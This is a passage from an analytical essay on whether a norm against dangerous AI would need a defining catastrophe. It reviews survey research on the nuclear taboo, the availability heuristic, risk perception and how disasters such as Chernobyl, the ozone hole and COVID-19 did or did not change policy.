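If people applied the norm against nuclear use to every country, they should object when other countries break it. In experiments in the United States and India, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz varied which country used the weapon. Support was no lower for use by an ally or partner than for use by people's own government. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, although none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

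### What people who oppose nuclear use object to

Polls that ask about nuclear weapons in general find much more opposition. Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025 for *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (2025). Eighty-one per cent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong, while 10 per cent thought them merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. The question had no option for people who think nuclear weapons are fundamentally different but might be justified in an extreme case, so the 81 per cent figure probably overstates how many Italians would rule out every use.

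Battistelli and Farruggia then asked the 81 per cent for their reasons. Just over half cited the serious and lasting harm to innocent civilians, and another 8 per cent cited damage to the environment. Fifteen per cent feared retaliation and 8 per cent feared setting a precedent. Only 18 per cent objected on principle, saying the weapons are immoral or illegal. So most people who said nuclear use is always wrong gave its consequences as the reason. People can hold a firm rule for practical reasons, but such a rule is easier to challenge by claiming that this time the consequences would be different. That claim is easier to make about smaller, more accurate bombs, which The National Interest warns could tempt leaders.

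The most durable argument against nuclear use is also about the future. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, showed Americans arguments for and against a nuclear strike together, as in a real public debate. CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects than a warning about precedent. Support fell when people read that American use might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, and it stayed lower even after they had read the other side.

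Sagan and Valentino argue that to persuade people, a message must be new to them, relevant to the case at hand and able to hold up against counterarguments. Moral arguments may fail the first test because Hiroshima is so well known. Most people have already heard that nuclear weapons kill civilians horribly, and have presumably taken it into account.

In Russia, fear of retaliation seems to play a similar role. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian politicians and commentators talked openly about nuclear strikes, and many observers expected the taboo to erode. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco ran a survey experiment on a representative Russian sample. Their institute, Peace Research Center Prague, reports in *New Publication* that approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion. Smetana and Onderco suggest that the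 idea of nuclear use had become more normal, but that greater worry about NATO retaliation offset this effect. If they are right, the taboo weakened even though approval stayed stable, and Russian restraint now depends more on deterrence than it did before the invasion.

### Whether surveys can measure a taboo

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the standard experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. In a real crisis, people would hear from parties and leaders they trust or detest, so Gelpi and Assaf built their own experiment around statements Donald Trump actually made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. The objection is fair, and Sagan and Valentino's later work on competing arguments answers only part of it. But it doesn't establish whether the standard experiments overstate or understate support for nuclear use. Sagan and Valentino think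 their own experiments probably understate it, because a mock article cannot reproduce the urgency and anger of 1945.

The details of a survey scenario can also push respondents towards an answer. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital. Battistelli and Farruggia point out that in the American version's headline, the Joint Chiefs, the country's top military officers, said a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. French respondents were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were at least as willing. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland replied that existing polls show relatively strong opposition to nuclear use in France, Britain and the United States.

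Battistelli and Farruggia try to reconcile the two sets of results by distinguishing opinions from attitudes. On their account, an ordinary poll records an opinion, which is detached and considered, while an experiment records an attitude, which is an emotional reaction to a threat. Both are real, and they can differ in the same person. This seems right, and it would explain how 81 per cent of one public can call nuclear use always wrong while half of another would choose it in a bad enough war. But it doesn't settle which would prevail in a crisis. A norm that people hold only when they are calm would do little to prevent nuclear use, because nobody proposes using nuclear weapons in calm times.

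Goddard and Larkin think the theory behind this survey research is too weak to explain why states have not used nuclear weapons or whether they will. They accept that the surveys provide impressive, if contested, evidence that norms do little to shape public attitudes. A taboo could exist mainly among officials, in military procedures and in what allies expect of one another, and a poll of the public would miss it.

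### What officials would do

Some evidence suggests that officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. In war games, political and military elites have often resisted recommending nuclear strikes. But they don't make such decisions in isolation from voters. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers asked 103 members of the British parliament, 406 British government employees in policy roles and 420 American ones to imagine advising their prime minister or president in a fictional crisis. In the scenario, Iran had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops with missiles and nerve agents. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

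| Likely to advise a nuclear strike | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians fell just short of statistical significance, probably because so few took part. In a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion made less difference, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Most participants in the experiment were not senior advisers, and they too were answering a hypothetical question. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that public surveys are irrelevant because elites decide. It also suggests that some officials do not treat nuclear use as unthinkable, since a third of the American employees would probably have advised it even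 with four-fifths of the public opposed.

Presidents can also influence public support for a nuclear attack. The War Prevention Initiative, summarising a 2021 study by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, notes that Americans were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the decision was the president's and not their own. If officials look to the public for permission and the public defers to the president, each is relying on the other to oppose an attack.

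Institutions may be more durable than either. Truman's rule that only the president can order nuclear use has outlasted almost everyone who remembers why he made it. Officials follow it without needing to recall photographs of Hiroshima, which shows how a norm can survive the memory behind it. But the rule also leaves the whole decision to one person, so it does much more to stop a general who is eager to use nuclear weapons than a president who is. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends training and decision procedures that guard against misleading comparisons, which implies that existing institutions may not correct for the habits of mind it describes.

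### Age, knowledge and testimony

If memory of Hiroshima sustained the taboo, older people should oppose nuclear use more than younger people do. In the 2015 American experiment, older people were more supportive of it. In Italy in 2025, younger people were more likely to think that nuclear use could be appropriate, as the memory theory predicts. The experiment on officials and parliamentarians found no consistent effect of age.

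These results mainly show that age is a poor proxy for memory of the bombing. Americans who could remember August 1945 were in their seventies or older by 2015, so most of the "older" people in that survey knew of the bombing from school, family and the Cold War. Many Americans of that generation also grew up with Truman's defence of it. The memory of an event encourages restraint only if people see the event as a catastrophe, and Americans had reasons to see the bombing differently. A single survey also can't separate the effect of age from that of growing up in a particular period.

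There is little direct evidence on whether knowing about Hiroshima, or hearing survivors speak, reduces support for using nuclear weapons. In the closest study, Koch and Wells found that vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack reduced Americans' support for one, on both moral and self-interested grounds. Without such information, substantial numbers supported nuclear use, which is why the War Prevention Initiative calls the taboo fragile. Survivors' testimony contains the same kind of detail, so it probably has at least some effect. But a change of mind during a survey may not last until a crisis years later, just as concern about floods can fade during the dry years that follow.

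The finding counts against the view that only lived memory matters. Koch and Wells's respondents had not been through a nuclear attack, yet a description of one was enough to sway some of them. But much of what anyone can accurately describe about a nuclear attack on a city comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so even this effect may draw indirectly on those bombings.

### What this means for the first premise

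The nuclear taboo today does not seem to rest mainly on the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Americans think worse of the bombings than they once did, but they have not become unwilling to repeat something like them. People now hold back largely because they worry that a strike would harm civilians and might provoke retaliation or lead others to copy it. Hiroshima informs the concern for civilians, but the fear of retaliation depends on other states' arsenals, and the worry about precedent depends on nobody having used the weapon for eighty years.

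A catastrophe may therefore start a norm without sustaining it. This means a norm against dangerous AI would not need lasting horror to survive, but it does not make one easier to start. The warning about precedent works for nuclear weapons because using them would break a long record of restraint, and a new norm has no such record.

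## How vivid memories change the judgment of risk

People would have to take the danger of AI seriously before they started a norm against dangerous AI, even if the norm could survive without lasting horror. According to Premise 2, people take seriously the dangers they can recall and discount the rest. Psychologists have studied a closely related claim for half a century, and their results support it less clearly than popular accounts suggest.

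### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability*. People use it when they estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances or associations could come to mind. They are good at sensing this ease without recalling any instances. In one study, 42 participants had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across sixteen such puzzles, the average guess correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the number of words people produced.

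The availability heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency affects recall. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat published experiments, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants.

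Another of the 1973 experiments used recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they could recall, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

Vividness can make something available, as with photographs of a burnt city, but words beginning with K also come to mind easily without being vivid. Fear is different from both, since someone can be terrified of flying and still know that the plane will almost certainly land safely. Relying on experience is not always a mistake. A farmer who has seen three floods in ten years and concludes that the river floods often is reasoning soundly. He would be making an availability error if he thought floods were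 more common only because the last one was dramatic.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear war by counting past cases, so recall of instances can't fully explain how people judge the dangers that matter most here. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people try to imagine how the present could lead to it. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they judge the event impossible or very unlikely. They also tend to consider only simple stories, in which most things stay as they are. This part of the 1973 paper is speculation rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that people will tend to doubt warnings of an AI catastrophe that would need several things to change at once. It also suggests that premise 2 is too strict, because a compelling story might partly substitute for a memory, and later experiments have found that merely imagining an event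 can make it seem more likely.

### What people think kills other people

The best-known evidence that recall distorts the judgment of real dangers comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They drew up a list of 41 causes of death in the United States, from fireworks to heart disease, and arranged them in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as unusually well-informed citizens, chose the more likely cause of death and estimated how many times more likely it was. Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but there were some striking exceptions:

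| More frequent cause, and the cause paired with it | How many times more frequent | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke, all accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Asthma, tornado | 20.9 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning, botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

On average, the students thought accidents killed about 25 times as many people as strokes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage had skewed these estimates, so they checked 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them fifteen times the space, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis.

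The researchers told some participants that publicity and memorable details lead to errors, and asked them to correct for this. These participants did no better than those who were not told, even in a further test where the researchers supplied the earlier, mistaken answers to improve on.

The study also found something that popular summaries tend to omit and that poses a difficulty for premise 2. When a separate group of participants estimated the number of deaths directly, they overestimated most of the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, yet the typical estimate was 37 or 88 deaths a year, depending on which reference figure the researchers had supplied. Reluctance to write down zero may explain some of this. But people clearly do not dismiss every danger that is absent from their own experience, at least when somebody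 asks them about it. Outside a survey, they have to think of a rare danger without that prompt.

Later evidence also casts doubt on the link with news coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, and found two, one German and one Swiss. In both countries, as in the United States, the media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths such as homicides and tornadoes. But only the American participants, studied in 1978, overestimated dramatic deaths relative to undramatic ones. When combined, the three sets of data favoured the absence of this bias.

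Pachur found that people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than the news. People may well discount examples that they know come from the media. This is still a form of availability, but a more selective one than the 1978 study described. Hardly anyone has a friend who died in a nuclear attack, and nobody has one who died in an AI catastrophe. If people trust cases from their own circle most, a disaster on another continent might change fewer minds than its coverage would suggest. Pachur adds that an estimate of how many people die is not the same as a sense of how risky something is, and that the media may still affect concern and the political agenda.

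### Is it the ease, or the examples?

The result of the experiment with famous names has two possible explanations. The participants may have relied on how easily the famous names came to mind, which is the theory's explanation, or they may have recalled more of the famous names and relied on the number. If the second explanation is right, the heuristic adds little to the obvious point that people judge by what they remember.

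In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested the two explanations against each other. They asked 40 German students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness out of ten. Six examples are fairly easy to recall, but twelve are hard. Students who described six assertive acts rated themselves at 6.3, while those who described twelve rated themselves at 5.2, despite having given twice as many examples. The pattern reversed for unassertive acts, with ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The students seemed to reason that if they struggled to recall examples of a behaviour, it could not be typical of them.

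The result was only marginally significant, but a second experiment with 158 students produced the same pattern. In a third, 78 students heard music while they tried to remember, and the researchers told them the music made certain memories easier to recall. When students could attribute how easy the task felt to the music, they stopped treating that ease as information about themselves.

The experiments are ingenious, but their finding may be wrong. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the original study with 661 participants and found no effect on assertiveness ratings. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes another failed replication, in a national sample of 1,323 Americans. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, but journals prefer to publish positive results, which can inflate the average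 across published studies. Replication Index reanalysed the literature, giving large studies more weight, and put the typical effect at close to zero. In its own collection of 128 studies, 83 per cent had reported a significant result, but it estimated from the strength of the evidence that only about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers had run would have produced one.

This weakens premise 2 only slightly, because it makes little difference to the politics of dangerous technology whether people respond to the feeling of easy recall or to the examples themselves. But anyone who relies on the availability heuristic should claim only that remembered cases weigh heavily in people's judgments, because the more precise theory about the feeling of ease now has much weaker support.

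### How long concern lasts

Floods are a good test outside the laboratory because they recur, officials record them, and people show how worried they are by buying insurance. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared American communities before and after large floods. The number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then declined steadily and returned to its original level after roughly nine years. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, which shows that news affects behaviour, but the rise was only about a third as large.

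Some of this is sensible, because a flood is evidence about the river. But a short memory is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, independent of other years. The chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent, and for eighty years it is about 45 per cent. A community that remembers only the last ten years will therefore have no disaster to recall about nine times out of ten, and if it judges by recall it will usually underrate the danger. The rest of the time it will remember a disaster and may overrate the danger by a factor of ten. A community that remembers eighty years will do much better, because it will have at least one disaster to recall about 55 per cent of the time.

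But even a lifetime of eighty years will probably not include one of the rarest disasters. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives a 92 per cent chance that none will happen in that time.

A careful person would learn very little from a few years without a disaster. Suppose she starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After ten years without one, she should still give the higher figure a probability of about 48 per cent. If at least one disaster happens in those ten years, she should raise that probability to about 91 per cent, which justifies a sharp increase in concern. But nine more quiet years should only lower it to about 90 per cent, so she would have no reason to lose all the extra concern within a decade, as the insurance figures suggest people do. Gallagher concluded that people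 behaved as though they were forgetting past floods or had incomplete information about them. Incomplete information would reflect less badly on their judgment, because families who move to a town after a flood may never have heard of it.

Memory can also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied flood plain management and called the people living there "very much prisoners of their experience". Managers seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the upper limit on losses worth worrying about, and they had trouble imagining a flood unlike those they had seen. Arguments for a defining catastrophe tend to leave this out. A society that had lived through a moderate AI disaster might feel safe once it had carefully guarded against another of the same kind and size.

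### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, bases a general theory of neglect on this difficulty in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, ruin it because each gains by taking more. Societies can often solve that problem because fisheries decline repeatedly and people learn from experience. Wiener's "uncommons" are catastrophes so rare and large that nobody gets a second chance to prevent them.

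He gives three reasons why societies neglect extreme catastrophes. Without past cases, people have nothing to recall. They also grow numb to very large numbers of victims, as many Americans did in the nuclear surveys. And the law is a weak deterrent, since a company or official who causes an extreme catastrophe may not survive to face a court, or may be able to pay for only a small fraction of the damage. This last reason is about incentives and would remain even if everyone judged the risk correctly.

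Wiener expects experts to worry about these risks more than the public does, the reverse of the familiar pattern in which experts try to calm an alarmed public. He thinks the strongest reason to act before a disaster is that society cannot learn about such a risk by experience, not merely that the risk is uncertain. He adds that precautions need care too, because they can create catastrophic risks of their own.

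His theory explains why people might neglect a danger, but it does not establish that they always do. Researchers who study risk perception have found many cases of people fearing a danger without a disaster to remember.

### Dread without a disaster

In the 1970s Paul Slovic, who also worked on the study of causes of death, and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, though they expected about a hundred times as many deaths in a disastrous year. No such year had occurred, and the surveys came before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

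Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that two qualities largely explained how people rated many hazards. "Dread risk" is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Dread risk was the stronger predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Neither quality requires a past disaster. DNA technology, for instance, ranked among the most "unknown" hazards although it had not caused one.

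This is the strongest psychological evidence against premise 2, but nuclear power is a weaker example than it looks. Its critics could imagine a reactor accident without remembering one because everyone already knew what radiation had done in Hiroshima and to the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. Some of the dread of nuclear power probably came from those events. DNA technology is a better example of fear without a remembered disaster, though even there people could draw on what they knew of epidemics.

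AI has several of the qualities that Slovic describes. It is new, its workings are hard to observe, and its developers disagree about what it could do. But familiarity can reduce fear long before anyone understands a technology properly. Someone who uses an AI system every day to write letters can easily remember hundreds of times when nothing terrible happened, and the availability heuristic would lead her to think the technology is safe. The public had no such everyday experience with hydrogen bombs.

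### When talk supplies the examples

Talk can also make a danger easy to recall. When someone expresses alarm, other people think of the danger more readily and find it more plausible, so some of them express alarm too. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). The cascade continues because people who know little about the danger take others' worry as evidence, and people who privately doubt it keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming callous or foolish. Activists, journalists and politicians who understand this can start a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and they closely resemble Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs.

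One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 a television programme broadcast an environmental group's warning that it could give children cancer. Parents stopped buying apples, schools took them off the menu, and within months the manufacturer had withdrawn Alar from use on food. Nobody could identify a child it had harmed. People still dispute how dangerous it was, and Kuran and Sunstein regard the episode as a warning about panic. Whether or not they are right, a frightening forecast, repeated often enough, led a company to give up a profitable product without any catastrophe.

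The debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s was somewhat similar. Scientists first won praise for warning of possible danger, but then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical. Some critics ended up vilifying the scientists whose caution had started the debate. People who warn about their own technology can presumably expect similar treatment.

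A cascade is not a reliable substitute for a disaster, though. Warnings compete with other messages, and an industry with a lot to lose can pay for reassuring ones. If most people say nothing about a danger, those who are worried may think they are alone and stay silent too. A real disaster is harder to argue away, though the fading of flood insurance suggests that its effect on personal caution may not last much longer than the effect of talk. Premise 2 is therefore true as a tendency. People give extra weight to dangers they or their neighbours have experienced and often neglect those nobody has, but dread and persistent talk can make them take a danger seriously without a disaster to remember.

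### From a frightening probability to a rule

Even when a memory or a television programme convinces people that a danger is likely, they still have to decide how to respond, and a prohibition is only one option. People who expect a flood can buy insurance or move to higher ground, and neither response implies, as a norm would, that anybody has behaved wrongly. For a norm to form, people also have to believe that somebody's choices cause the danger, agree on which choices, and have some hope that others will refrain too.

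Without that hope, fear can have the opposite effect. Truman's horror at the bombings did not stop him from building many more bombs, and the Soviet Union made its own while calling for a ban. A government convinced that advanced AI is dangerous may likewise decide that it would be most dangerous in a rival's hands, and build it faster. Others may become fatalistic. People who think a catastrophe will come whatever they do have no reason to hold back, even if they come to see it as more likely.

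Alar disappeared from apples quickly, partly because only one company made it and any parent could refuse to buy the fruit. Dangerous AI has many developers, in countries that distrust one another, and most of the people at risk from it are not its customers.

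## When disasters change policy and when they do not

When people cannot stop a danger by refusing to buy a product, they need governments to act. According to premise 3, governments restrain dangerous technologies after disasters and seldom before. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies have made binding international agreement on AI close to impossible, and that rapid progress may come only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They add that past crises have often produced rules, but not reliably good ones.

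### How a disaster becomes a political issue

Governments can leave a policy unchanged for decades even when experts know what is wrong with it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this stability using political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", an arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. For years the Atomic Energy Commission and a single congressional committee dominated American nuclear power, which most people associated with cheap and safe energy. A disaster can break such a monopoly because most of the new attention it brings is hostile.

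John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, tried to explain when attention leads to change. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes his scheme as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions people want the government to fix, the policy stream contains proposals that experts and officials have already worked out, and the politics stream includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period when the politics are favourable and an advocate can join a problem to a ready proposal. A disaster can make a problem impossible to ignore, but it cannot supply the proposal and may not change who is in power.

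Birkland, who studies disasters, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, affects a particular place or group, causes harm or suggests that harm is possible, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls such an event a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell how much attention it will get until afterwards. Flying is safer than driving, but aviation has more focusing events because a crash kills many people in one place at once. Two crashes close together have a greater effect than one because people may see a trend in what they would otherwise dismiss as a fluke.

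Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. How they did so depended on the kind of event and on which groups were already active. After a disaster, some groups try to widen the debate while others try to contain it.

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Afterward, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. Television had shown oil-covered birds and seals in what viewers thought of as pristine wilderness, so the companies had little to gain from discussing the details. In 1990 Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers.

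The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Nuclear industry representatives told Congress that the accident was a success because the plant's backup systems had prevented something worse. The two sides in the nuclear debate agreed on most of the facts but drew opposite conclusions. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

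Birkland once thought that a disaster directs attention to its real causes, but he now considers that view incomplete. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried box cutters through airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress addressed screening and cockpit doors, but advocates also used the attacks to promote better bomb detectors, checks on airport workers and many other measures they already wanted. The quickest result was the USA Patriot Act, and the political right had wanted most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks was set up more than a year later. Congress could act quickly because it had proposals ready, whether or not they addressed what had gone wrong.

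### Seven cases compared

The cases that people cite most often in debates about AI differ in almost every respect:

| Event | Harm | Cause | People harmed | Institutions already in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Equipment failure and operator error | None measurably, though about 140,000 left home | American nuclear regulator, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | American safety reforms, no treaty |
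| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, and perhaps 9,000 later from cancer (disputed) | Explosion in a Soviet reactor | Mainly Soviet citizens, with fallout across Europe | IAEA | Two conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | Expected rise in skin cancer | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals | Potentially everyone | UN Environment Programme | Binding phase-out of CFCs from 1987 |
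| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Over $2 trillion in lost asset value | American mortgage losses spreading through banks | All major economies | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | Stricter bank regulation in many countries |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 later cancer deaths | Earthquake and tsunami | Mainly people in Japan | IAEA, Chernobyl conventions | Non-binding international plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $8 billion | Hackers using a known software flaw | Hospitals and firms in about 100 countries | National cybersecurity agencies | British reforms, little international change |
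| COVID-19, from 2019 | Over 7 million recorded deaths | A virus of disputed origin | Every country | World Health Organization (WHO) | Weak pandemic agreement in 2025 |

Across the seven events, the amount of harm poorly predicted the strength of the agreement that followed. COVID-19 killed far more people than the other six events combined but led to one of the weakest agreements. Nobody could attribute a specific death to the ozone hole, yet it preceded the strictest treaty of the seven.

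The three nuclear accidents make the fairest comparison because they involve the same technology. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries studied the accident, but nobody had much reason to propose a treaty, because no fallout had reached them and the United States could fix its own rules. People often credit a famous disaster with a change that began years earlier, as many do when they say the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in America. Baumgartner and Jones found that the civilian nuclear option was already practically dead by 1974, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident.

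Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Governments realised that no treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours. The IAEA already had members from both Cold War blocs, and it had experts who could draft a text. By September 1986, states had adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance after them.

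These conventions are the standard example of a disaster producing international law quickly, but neither restrained anyone from building or running a reactor. That restraint came from national politics. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, and the Soviet Union built new ones more slowly. After Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan, partly because conventions on warning and assistance already existed. Individual countries again went further. Germany, which the accident had not touched, decided to shut down all its reactors, and Japan shut its own and later reopened some. Counting only treaties would make it seem that Chernobyl mattered and Fukushima did not, and would miss most of the restraint that followed the two accidents.

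Of these cases, ozone led to the strongest restraint but least resembled a catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on ozone, in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the hole over Antarctica, although AI Impacts lists the treaty among the results of that discovery. Measurements of the hole confirmed the forecast of damage and made the problem urgent at a time when DuPont, a leading manufacturer, was ready to sell substitutes and the UN Environment Programme had negotiations under way. Governments responded by agreeing on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances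 compared with 1990.

The financial crisis gave every major government the same problem at the same time. Regulators already understood how losses spread from bank to bank, and central banks had the power to act without long negotiations. The new rules, known as Basel III, strengthened requirements for the capital banks hold against losses. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the rules.

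WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. No international body had the authority to do more, but Chatham House, the institute that published Wilkinson and colleagues' paper, reports that worldwide criticism helped to establish that hospitals are off limits to state hackers. This is the closest result in the table to a new norm, though the case would be stronger with evidence that states had stopped attacking hospitals.

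During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another. Nobody has settled whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and the dispute has made it harder to agree on what to restrain. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts found some efforts to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but no significant change in policy. The pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

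### The conditions for a lasting response

Chatham House studied the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 to find out when a crisis leads to lasting rules. It concluded that lasting rules are most likely when nobody can deny the problem, all major powers suffer alike, the field has experts whose authority people accept, and a body that can coordinate the response already exists. The nuclear and ozone cases suggest that it also helps if investigators can trace the cause and governments can adopt a solution at once.

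All of these conditions probably help, but the cases don't show that any one of them is essential. Chernobyl changed policy even though it did not harm all major powers alike, since the United States received little of the fallout. The pandemic response failed even though COVID-19 harmed every major power and the WHO already existed. Chatham House reasonably attributes that failure to distrust of experts, the disputed origin of the virus and the WHO's weakness. But with three cases and four conditions, a missing condition can nearly always be found to explain a failure. Chatham House also says that lasting reform needs the main actors' incentives to align, which is nearly circular because governments with aligned incentives already want to agree.

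A table like this one will also tend to exaggerate how often disasters lead to reform, because people are less likely to remember a disaster that changed nothing. All seven events in it are famous, some partly because of what followed them.

Some evidence for preparing institutions in advance comes from simulations rather than history. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes simulated AI crises run for the research organisation RAND. In these exercises, international negotiations were too slow to help, and governments depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. A real emergency might make diplomats work faster, as Chernobyl did, but in 1986 they already had the IAEA to work through.

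### What usually follows a disaster

A better test would include the disasters that nobody remembers. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this. It uses the grades, from one to five, that 85 countries gave their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. It compares the change in each country's average grade between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how many floods, storms and other natural disasters the country suffered in the earlier period, and how severe they were by its own historical standards.

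Sixty-three of the countries reported improvement, but those with more or worse disasters did not improve more than the others and, if anything, improved slightly less. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had suffered similarly severe disasters, yet Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

The study relies on governments grading themselves, and a government may grade itself more harshly just after a disaster, which would hide some progress. Many of the disasters were also fairly ordinary. Australia counted as harder hit than usual with 21 deaths, and nobody would expect that toll to transform national policy. We can therefore infer little from the results about a catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima. But they are good evidence against the general claim that governments learn from disasters, which seems much stronger than it is because of the famous cases.

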